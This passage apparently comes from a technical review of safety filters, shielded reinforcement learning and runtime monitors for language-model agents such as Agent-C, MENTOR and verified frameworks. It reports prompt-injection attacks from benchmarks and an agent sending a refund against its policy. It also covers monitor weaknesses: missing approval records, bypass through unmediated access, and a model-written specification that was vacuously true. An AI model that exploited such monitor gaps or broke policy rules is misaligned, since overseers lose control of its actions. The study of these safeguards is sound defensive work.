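Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for obstacles that the sensors have not yet detected. It lets a robot move only if the robot can still stop within space it has confirmed to be free. With a clear view of 25 metres, a car could drive at up to 20 m/s, but in fog that cut the view to 9 metres, the limit fell to 12 m/s. The safety proof assumes a stationary environment and a perception system that never reports occupied space as free.

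Worst-case assumptions restrict a robot much more when people and vehicles are moving around it. If every pedestrian might step in front of the robot, it may not move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge onto a motorway. Some filters narrow their assumptions as they observe how people behave. This restores some movement but usually gives up the guarantee of safety for all future times, because a person may still do something that the filter ruled out.

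In simulations of vision-language-action models, a practical filter fell short of its guarantee. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for AEGIS, a barrier filter of the kind Huang and colleagues used. Across eight object-handling settings, AEGIS raised the average share of collision-free runs from 23% to 75% and average task success from 54% to 80%, but it prevented every collision in only two settings. This may be because AEGIS, as *VLSA* (2025) describes it, identifies only the most critical obstacle, so its guarantee does not cover the others.

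### Safe driving that fails the mission

A filter can keep a vehicle safe and still let the primary controller make the mission impossible. A self-driving car might skip a required stop, or take a detour that uses too much fuel, without coming near another vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor to cover such errors. Its specification includes required checkpoints, forbidden areas and a fuel budget as well as collision limits. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission.

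Like the delivery drone's deadline, the fuel budget lets a monitor enforce arrival at the goal. But the monitor then needs a model of the mission, so engineers have to revise it whenever the task changes.

In simulation, the researchers inserted faults into the route planner's commands and ran each design 108 times. The car completed 44% of its missions both without runtime assurance and with a conventional Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised this to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a forbidden area from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test with a learned controller and 36 runs per design, success rose from 28% to 75%.

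The car completed 52% of its missions with a one-step prediction, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight, so going from four steps to eight added little. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far it looked ahead.

The backup, which followed the lane and slowed down, was the weakest part of the design. The mission failed in 30 runs with the new monitor, and the backup had taken over in all of them. In 24 of those runs the car also broke a driving-safety limit, so the backup did not reliably provide even the basic protection expected of a conventional monitor.

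## What happens when a learner trains behind a shield

In theory, a learner behind a fixed shield still converges to the best policy the shield permits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) similarly proves that safety filters need not lower the performance a learner can eventually reach. These proofs don't establish how quickly real algorithms learn behind a monitor, how often the monitor must override the trained policy, or how the policy behaves without the monitor. Researchers have measured these effects, mostly on small simulated tasks.

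### Dependence on the monitor

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They had found that almost all the improvements claimed for earlier safe-learning methods disappeared under fair comparison. For example, some researchers had tuned their own method's settings but not its rival's.

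In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that drops as the two get closer. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of task, algorithm, monitor and training method, then tested each agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with a Simplex monitor that simulates the backup before each decision. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

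| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps over the speed limit per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Monitor, executed actions recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Agents that trained behind the monitor without a penalty docked well while it was active but badly when it was removed. The monitor had kept them slow during training, so they never needed to learn to slow down on their own.

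Penalizing interventions did little here, perhaps because the penalty was only 0.001 per step. The monitor intervened on about 108 steps per run, for a total penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In three dimensions, agents trained with the same kind of monitor and penalty docked in 89% of runs with the monitor and 92% without it, and the monitor almost never intervened. Even within one setting, some agents became dependent on the monitor and others did not, depending on the random numbers used in training.

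A learner can also depend on its shield even when it succeeds about as often without it. Agents trained without a penalty behind a Simplex monitor that used a precomputed safe set docked about equally often with the monitor on (85%) and off (83%). But with it off, they broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a monitor and penalizing violations was most effective. They judged methods mainly by how well agents performed with the monitor off, which is a demanding standard for a system that will always have one. An agent trained without a monitor also breaks the rules while it learns, so they recommend a monitor with a penalty where that would be unacceptable.

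### Which action gets the credit

When a shield replaces an action the learner proposed, the learner can keep proposing that action indefinitely if the reward is credited to it. Crediting the reward to the executed action avoids this but gives the learner no information about how dangerous its proposal was.

Whether the learner should record the proposed action or the executed one depends on the algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can use the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that their own current policy chose every recorded action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that these algorithms must therefore record the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment.

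Hamilton and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When PPO recorded the executed actions, its agents docked in at most 3% of runs, whichever monitor was used. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the monitor but averaged only 65 without it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, balanced the pendulum equally well whichever action it recorded. Hamilton and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a lack of exploration near the boundary, but the mismatch between recorded and chosen actions seems at least as likely a cause. The docking results can't show which explanation is right, because SAC rarely docked even without a monitor.

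### Choosing a penalty

A constant penalty treats a slight correction and a drastic one alike. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead subtract an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

r′ = r − α‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²,

where r is the ordinary reward and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so an agent trying to follow the path exactly would hit the boundary. The predictive filter looked 20 control steps ahead. In the filtered runs, they also started each attempt from a state the filter could keep safe. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible return, or total reward, was 250.

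| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

With a weak penalty, the agent flew best with the filter but could barely fly without it. Raising α to 10 removed this dependence and reduced the return only slightly, while α = 100 made the agent too cautious. The stronger penalties also made flight smoother, because the agent stopped repeatedly proposing actions that the filter had to correct. But every version broke the limits without the filter, so even an agent whose performance didn't drop when the filter was removed still needed it for safety.

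Training with the filter raised the return by 7% over training with neither a filter nor a penalty, but by only 2% over the best penalty alone. After training in simulation, the best filtered controller scored 20% higher than the unpenalized one over five flights on a real drone, but only 1.5% higher than the one trained with a penalty and no filter. The filter's main benefit was that it almost eliminated violations during the first set of training runs.

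### Policies that lean on the boundary

If a monitor prevents every crash and its interventions carry no penalty, training does not discourage the learner from approaching the boundary. The clearest measurements come from the docking agents trained with a safety filter and no penalty. The filter corrected them on 288 of 327 steps in an average run, or 88%. They docked in 96% of runs with the filter on and 23% with it off.

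Part of that 88% arose because the filter is conservative. It also corrected 17% of the steps of agents that had trained without a monitor, even though those agents broke the speed limit only about once per run when left alone. But the filter-trained agents did push against the limit, since they broke it on 92% of their steps without the filter. A penalty reduced the corrections to 39% of steps.

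In the most extreme cases, the backup controller chooses most of the actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, so that they would communicate less often. When the researchers fixed the waiting time and the learner chose only the command, the monitor overrode it on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum task. The result was in effect a standard linear controller with a neural network attached. We can infer little about what the network has learned from a high success rate in such a system.

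### Faster and slower learning

A shield can speed up learning because an agent that does not crash has more time to find a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six grid tasks in which the agent could see only part of its surroundings. The shield tracked every state the agent might be in and allowed an action only if it was safe in all of them. It required information about which transitions were possible, but not their probabilities.

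In one task, an agent had to cross a maze of hidden traps. When moving at random, an unshielded agent crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one could not crash and reached the exit after about 47, so the shielded learner encountered the reward from the start. In another task, an unshielded learner settled in a corner where patrolling robots could not reach it, and never went to the goal. The shield generally helped the five learning algorithms the researchers tried, although two still had difficulty finding the best policy.

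The shield helped much less when an agent had to reach a door before a faster robot caught it. The shield rarely blocked anything, and the actions it did block would seldom have led to a collision. A random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, so the learner still had to wait a long time for its first reward.

Newer experiments also show faster learning. Könighofer and colleagues used PPO to train a drone to deliver packages while avoiding another drone. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time and never collided, although the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. In a second task, wind could push the drone into a building, and the researchers compared shields that allowed a collision risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. The agents allowed some risk learned fastest and earned the most reward.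 The zero-risk shield forced the drone to take a long detour around the buildings, while the unshielded agent took the shortest and most dangerous route.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present software that adds shields to standard training programs. They tested it on two grid tasks, with five runs per setting. On slippery ground beside lava, agents behind shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal, but kept falling into the lava during training. In the other task, where an opponent patrolled the grid, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal without being caught, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

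These comparisons favour shielding because the shield starts with an accurate model of the danger, whereas the unshielded agent has to discover the danger. They support using such a model when one exists, but do not show that building one takes less effort than training for longer.

Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that unsafe experience may help an agent understand its task, and a restrictive shield prevents that experience. Hamilton and colleagues found that Simplex monitors usually led to better agents than filters did. They suggest that a monitor that intervenes only at the last moment lets the agent explore a wider range of situations.

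In simulation, training with the predictive filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues took about twice as much computing time to reach a return of 200 as training without it. The learner needed 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took five times as long. The filter could still be worthwhile on a real robot, where each step is slow and a crash is expensive.

The evidence on final performance is mixed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues cite work, including a 2023 survey and benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, showing that filtered training needs less data and occasionally improves the final result. In *Learning When to Act*, where longer intervals between commands are better, removing the monitor and its penalty together shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. This test cannot separate the monitor's effect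 from the penalty's.

### Removing the shield gradually

Engineers may want to train a learner behind a shield and later remove the shield, for instance because it is too restrictive. Carr and colleagues compared two ways of removing it, using REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm, over 5,000 training episodes. After 1,000 episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

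| Shield during training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

A learner that has only chosen from a list of safe actions has no experience of the others. If the shield suddenly disappears, the learner has to find out by trial which of them are dangerous. Gradual removal exposes it to occasional bad outcomes while the shield still prevents most of them.

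Twenty-seven violations is a small number for a simulated robot in a grid but could be far too many for a real machine. The final policy also kept making occasional mistakes. Gradual removal is therefore best suited to rules for which occasional violations are acceptable.

### Shields that are themselves learned

When no model of the environment exists, an agent can try to learn its shield from experience. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to earn rewards and a second, the recovery policy, to avoid violations. The shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the recovery policy. If the estimate is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. The shield can estimate this probability from a known model, a learned model, or directly from past outcomes.

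A learned shield makes the credit problem worse. Early in training, it may let through a dangerous action that earns a high reward, and the learner may then keep proposing that action. Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this by giving every rejected action a value of zero. They assume that rewards are never negative, so a rejected action cannot look better than an allowed one. They prove that the learner then converges to the best policy within the shield's limits.

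A shield computed from a learned model has a weaker safety guarantee than one computed from a known model. The guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones. The shield is therefore least protective early in training, when the agent has little experience of its environment.

In small simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the learned shields met their safety targets in almost all cases, with exceptions mostly in larger environments. The researchers also tested a neural-network version on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. Over five runs, this version scored higher than the other safe-learning methods and had a low violation rate. The neural-network version's safety guarantee depends on how accurately the network predicts the game.

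With the known-model version of Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, a learner can use the risk it is allowed. In a media-streaming task with a permitted failure probability of 4%, the learner failed in about 4.9% of runs, a difference within experimental error. With a rival shield that divided the allowed risk among possible next states, it failed in only 1% of runs but earned less reward. In three other tasks, the learner using Goodall and Belardinelli's shield earned more reward while staying well below its risk limit.

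### When the shield's model is wrong

None of these experiments properly tests whether a learner drifts towards errors in its shield's model. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the simulated environment, so the two match by construction.

The closest evidence comes incidentally from work by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. In their first simulations, the filter's model was very accurate, and the learners broke limits on about 0.2% of training steps whatever the penalty. To prepare controllers for the real drone, the researchers used a simulator with added noise and randomly varied dynamics, while the filter relied on a simplified linear model. Violations rose to 11.9% of training steps with α = 0.1, 6.3% with α = 1 and 2.7% with α = 10.

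One would expect this pattern if learners that push harder against a filter run into its errors more often. But the results varied so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance. The filter was also allowed to relax its limits when it could not satisfy them, which could account for some of the violations. The figures are averages over training, so they do not show whether violations became more common as the learner improved.

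On the real drone, the filter allowed for a model error of 0.0515, although the largest error the researchers had measured was 0.1267. The controllers had already finished training, so they could not learn to exploit the gap.

In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, one monitor was too restrictive rather than too permissive, and it intervened on every step. Agents that had trained without it docked in 80% of runs when it was off and 3% when it was on, and agents that trained behind it never learned to dock. An overly restrictive monitor is easy to notice because the task fails, but one that wrongly permits a dangerous shortcut may go unnoticed for longer, since the agent's reward can rise until the first accident.

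A direct test would train some learners behind a shield with a known error in one part of the environment and others behind a correct shield, and compare how often each group entered that part as training continued.

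## Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, functions that search a database, send an email or issue a refund, for example. The model writes each tool call as text, and ordinary software carries it out. Engineers can put a monitor between these two steps. The model is then the primary controller, and its tool calls are the actions. The backup usually just refuses the call, and the model then tries something else. Refusing an action is more often safe for a shop's customer-service agent than for a car approaching a wall.

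The specification is harder to write for a language-model agent than for a car or other robot, whose rules concern distances and speeds. An agent's rules often come from manuals written for people, and they include some that no monitor can check.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program step by step and halting it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, so any rule it can enforce must meet three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Later steps must not be able to repair a violation, because the program could stop before the repair. Every violation must be identifiable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Schneider adds that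 replacing a bad step with an acceptable one, as a shield does, makes no material difference.

For a shop's customer-service agent, the result sorts rules as follows:

| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before the agent has checked the customer's identity | Yes | The violation happens at one particular call, and the earlier calls show whether the check took place |
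| The shop eventually refunds every cancelled order | No | However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come |
| Replies to one customer reveal nothing about another | Not exactly | The answer depends on how the agent would have replied if the other customer's data had been different |
| Do not mislead the customer | Only if someone can define which messages are misleading | The answer depends on what the text means and what the customer already believes |

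History-based access control rules permit or deny an action based on what a program did earlier. Basin (2012) classifies these rules as enforceable. The refund rule is history-based.

Engineers can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. Schneider gives the example of banning a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The rule prevents the program from leaking the file but also blocks harmless messages after the read, so a customer-service agent under this rule could not answer a customer after looking up an order.

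The rule against misleading customers fails for a different reason. Nobody has a test for misleading messages that a simple monitor could apply. Given a complete list of such messages, the rule would be a safety property, because sending one would be a bad event at an identifiable moment. Engineers can use a second language model as a judge, but the monitor is then another unverified component.

A monitor that can only halt cannot enforce even all safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce the delivery drone's 30-minute deadline, because it cannot keep time from passing and halting the drone would not make it arrive on time.

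Several halting monitors used together enforce all of their rules, because each one only rules out runs, and ruling out more runs cannot violate a safety property. Backup controllers on an aircraft lack this advantage. However, a large set of halting monitors can leave an agent unable to do anything useful.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They required that a monitor's output always obey the rule being enforced, and that a run that already obeyed the rule keep its meaning. They proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

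Suppose a shop exchanges items by cancelling one order and placing another, and must never do only one of the two. After the cancellation, the run breaks the rule until the new order goes through. A halting monitor would have to block the cancellation, which would prevent every exchange that starts this way. An editing monitor can hold the cancellation until the model also requests the new order, then carry out both.

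This works only if the model can continue without the result of the call. If it needs a credit number that the cancellation produces, it has to wait for a call that the monitor is holding back.

### Agent-C: checking calls while the model writes them

Many rules in a customer-service manual concern the order of events, such as identifying the customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for such rules.

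In one of their tests, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges each tool call against a written policy, opened the order without identifying her. For Agent-C, a developer writes a formal rule that the agent may open an order only after it has searched for the customer by email address and found a customer who owns the order. To check ownership, Agent-C reads the shop's database through small lookup functions that the tools' developers supply.

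Software translates the rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some of the steps in a run. In simplified form, the result is

∀t (step t opens order o → ∃t′ < t such that step t′ identified the owner of o).

The language can also require that one call follow another, that a call happen at least once, or that an argument never take a certain value. When the model begins a tool call, Agent-C works through these steps:

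1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts in the database that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run and translates the record into logic.
4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, checks whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
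5. If it could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name, and the model generates another call.
6. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which becomes part of the model's next prompt.

To delete part of a call, Agent-C needs the model's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word). Companies that sell access to closed models do not provide all of these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C discards the whole output and prompts the model again.

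If Sofia's agent opens the order in its first call, the solver finds a contradiction, because the rule requires an earlier step and the record contains none. Agent-C then rejects the call. If the rule is instead that the agent must close every file it opens, the solver accepts the opening, because a later step could still close the file. If the model then tries to end the session with the file open, Agent-C marks the session as ending in error, but it can't make the model close the file.

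Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules before a call, it also complies after any call that Agent-C allows. Unlike with a statistical test, retries do not weaken this guarantee, because the solver's verdict on a call stays the same however often the model proposes it, provided the record and database have not changed. If the solver finds no answer within two minutes, the call does not go ahead.

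### Results and what they measure

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They compared it with DynaGuard and with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor. They report averages over three trials and count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Agent | Retail: followed rules | Retail: completed | Airline: followed rules | Airline: completed |
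|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no monitor | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-5, no monitor | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no monitor | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |

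The 100% scores are what the proof predicts. They are evidence that the software works as designed, but they cannot show that the formal rules capture everything in the shop's manual. Part of the rise in completed tasks comes from the scoring, since an agent that finished the job but broke a rule counted as failing. Still, the monitor did not make the agents less useful overall, which many people would expect of a strict monitor. (The paper's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a completion rate of 75.2% with Agent-C, but its tables imply about 69% across all 165 tasks.)

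For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which a customer requests something the policy forbids. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the retail tasks and 12% of the airline tasks. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to a PayPal account, and the model tried to send it there although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, no agent carried out a forbidden request. This follows from the 100% scores, because the researchers counted harm only where the agent had also broken the policy.

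Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a monitor. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, deleting only part of a call led to more completed retail tasks than starting again (42% compared with 37%) and used fewer tokens.

Agent-C's guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call. It also depends on how events are recorded. Some rules require the customer's confirmation, but τ-bench has no tool for recording it, so the researchers added one to the agent's tools. Meeting such a rule therefore shows that the agent recorded a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one.

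### Steering the agent towards a permitted call

An agent that receives only refusals may keep proposing calls that the monitor blocks. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) supplements refusals with advice about what to do next. In its example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything, forbids flights for trips under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full.

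MENTOR turns the ordering rules into a game between the agent and its environment, as shield synthesis does. For each position, it marks the tools that would make a violation unavoidable and those that bring the agent closer to finishing. A solver checks arguments such as the travel class. If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance first.

MENTOR also blocks the call that ends the session until the agent has booked the trip. This turns the requirement "the agent eventually books the trip" into one that a monitor can enforce, "the agent does not finish before it has booked the trip". The agent may still never finish, for instance if it keeps making other permitted calls.

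In this design, a group of language models translates the manual into formal rules and tests them on example runs. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on these examples does not prove the translation correct. While the agent runs, another model converts plain-language tool outputs into the events used in the rules. The check is deterministic, but some of its inputs come from this model, which can make mistakes.

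The researchers report that MENTOR improved compliance across eight domains, and that small open models using MENTOR followed procedures better than proprietary models without it.

### What the record of a run contains

A rule about earlier events is useful only if the record includes those events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on runs that other researchers had already published. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for a logic that can describe events, their data and the time between them. They replayed each recording without running an agent and noted where a rule was broken.

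They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. One set of recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. Another came from STAC, whose attacks chain calls that each look harmless.

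The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because users often ask the agent to move money.

Kekatos and colleagues trace the false alarms to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined contains an approval, so the condition "unless someone approved it earlier" never applies. The rule then flags every action of a risky type, which a keyword list could do equally well. Three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly, so the monitoring software did not cause the false alarms.

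A more specific rule, which flags a payment only if the payee is missing from earlier account data, did better where the recordings contained the necessary data. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a legitimate run the payee appears in the transaction history, whereas in an attack the payee's account number appears only in an email. The calls are the same in both runs, so a monitor that checks only the last call cannot distinguish them. On the banking tasks, replacing the general rule on payments with the specific one reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but a larger comparison across many models confirmed the reduction.

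The record also has to be trustworthy, since some of its text comes from outsiders. The original payee rule could treat such text as genuine account data, so the researchers changed it to accept a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This defeated the tampering they tested. On recordings without tampering, detection and false alarms were the same for both versions, so a benchmark with no attacker could not have revealed the weakness.

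Missing approvals result partly from a benchmark's design. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction and never speaks again, so the agent cannot ask for approval. In τ-bench, the customer stays in the conversation, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives permission before the agent makes a change. Agent-C could enforce detailed rules there partly because it had a customer who could answer, the results of earlier calls, and access to the shop's database.

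None of the attack recordings contains real timestamps either, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules about time. One rule allowed the agent to export data only if the user had consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly correctly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours. For future benchmarks, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve items for every event, including the time, the recipient, any approval, the source of the data and the state before and after.

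In the study, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. These figures do not measure how many attacks a working monitor would prevent, because a live agent might have acted differently after a refusal. Rules of this kind also cannot catch harm that lies entirely in the wording of a message, and such harm accounted for about 29% of the STAC cases.

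### Containment verification

The proof for Agent-C covers only the algorithm, so the program that implements it could still contain a bug. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply formal proof to the agent framework, the software that receives the model's output and carries out its actions. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

The proof represents the language model as a procedure with no code. Dafny assumes only that this procedure returns an action of a certain type, which consists of a fixed list of possible actions and their arguments, such as "read a file" with a file path. The proof therefore has to cover every action of that type. This technique is called havoc.

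The policy applies to boundary events, the framework's effects on the outside world. If an agent may read only files in the folder "project" and the model requests a payroll file in another folder, the framework must reject the request. The proof represents this rejection as an event with no effect. The policy can refer to the model's action, the resulting event, and the framework's state before and after.

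The theorem connects two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model is a short description of safe behaviour, and the operational model describes in detail how the framework processes actions. The theorem has two premises:

- In the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
- The operational model refines the abstract one, which means that the abstract model can match each of its steps.

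It follows that every step of the operational model satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.

Refinement has three conditions. First, the two models must start in corresponding states. Second, if the operational model responds to an action while the two are in corresponding states, the abstract model must be able to respond to the same action with a corresponding event and reach a corresponding state. Third, if the abstract step satisfies the policy, the matching operational step must satisfy it too.

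The proof takes an arbitrary run of the operational model and builds a matching abstract run one step at a time, using the same actions. By the first premise, every step of the abstract run satisfies the policy. By the third condition of refinement, so does every step of the operational run. The abstract model allows only a rejection for the payroll file, so if the operational model opened the file, that step would have no abstract match and Dafny would reject the proof.

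The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its actions. It covers every sequence of actions the model could produce, so it still holds if the model is more capable or is trying to cause harm. Unlike runtime assurance for machines, containment verification needs no environment model, because the policy applies only to what the framework does. An approved tool could therefore delete the wrong records without the framework violating the policy.

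### Complete mediation and the trusted parts

The theorem describes the modelled framework. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework's list of actions and corresponds to an event in the model. This assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, amounts to complete mediation.

A proof about the framework cannot establish this, because it also depends on everything around the framework. If the program that runs a shop's agent also gives it direct access to the payments database, the agent can bypass even a verified refund rule. Moon and Varshney say the theorem does not cover direct calls to Python, open access to files or the network, operating system flaws or hardware faults. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on its computer.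 But sandboxes are generally not formally verified, and they mention a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

Complete mediation is often easier to arrange for a physical machine than for a language-model agent. A car's brakes and steering receive commands through a few known channels, whereas an agent on an ordinary computer may have many ways to reach files, networks and other programs. Engineers have to close each one or route it through the monitor.

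Several other parts must still be trusted. People have to write the right policy and correctly define which states and events correspond. Dafny's proof checker and compiler must work, and a small piece of software must convert the model's text into a valid action. The language model, its training and its prompts do not need to be trusted.

The policy can cover file access, network connections, payments and database changes, but not truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what a message means. For example, a verified framework could limit a customer-service agent to emailing the shop's own customers, but it could not stop the agent from misleading them.

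The list of actions also determines how useful the guarantee is. A policy can set precise limits on an action that refunds one order to its original payment method. But an action that runs any command on the computer could have almost any effect, so a policy that allowed it would guarantee very little.

### What Moon and Varshney verified

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines, with four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. They say this is the first formal proof of its kind for an agent framework.

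Dafny compiles the verified version into Python. The guarantee is meant for that compiled program and would not cover an agent that kept running PocketFlow's original code. When the researchers sent the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny checked them. A model that can read a program may write a specification that only describes what the program already does, which would rule nothing out. To prevent this, the researchers withheld the program from the model while it wrote the safety properties. They also damaged each proof in two ways and required Dafny to reject both versions.

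These precautions were not always enough. The researchers also tried the method on an agent that may read only documents on an approved list. Their specification template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the model had access to the program, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were ever recorded. The specification passed every check but placed no limit on which documents the agent could read. When the model did not have access to the program, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, and the rule worked as intended. Moon and Varshney propose another check that would reject any rule about events that can never occur.

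Checking the proofs took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework, so computing time was not an obstacle at this size. The next step is larger frameworks such as LangChain, whose interfaces can have dozens of action types, each of which the proof has to cover.

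## Gatekeepers in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Containment verification can limit which files an agent opens, but it does not model what happens in the world afterwards. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim to cover those consequences too, even for systems more intelligent than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general framework.

They start by observing that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of testing, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

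### Environment model, specification and verifier

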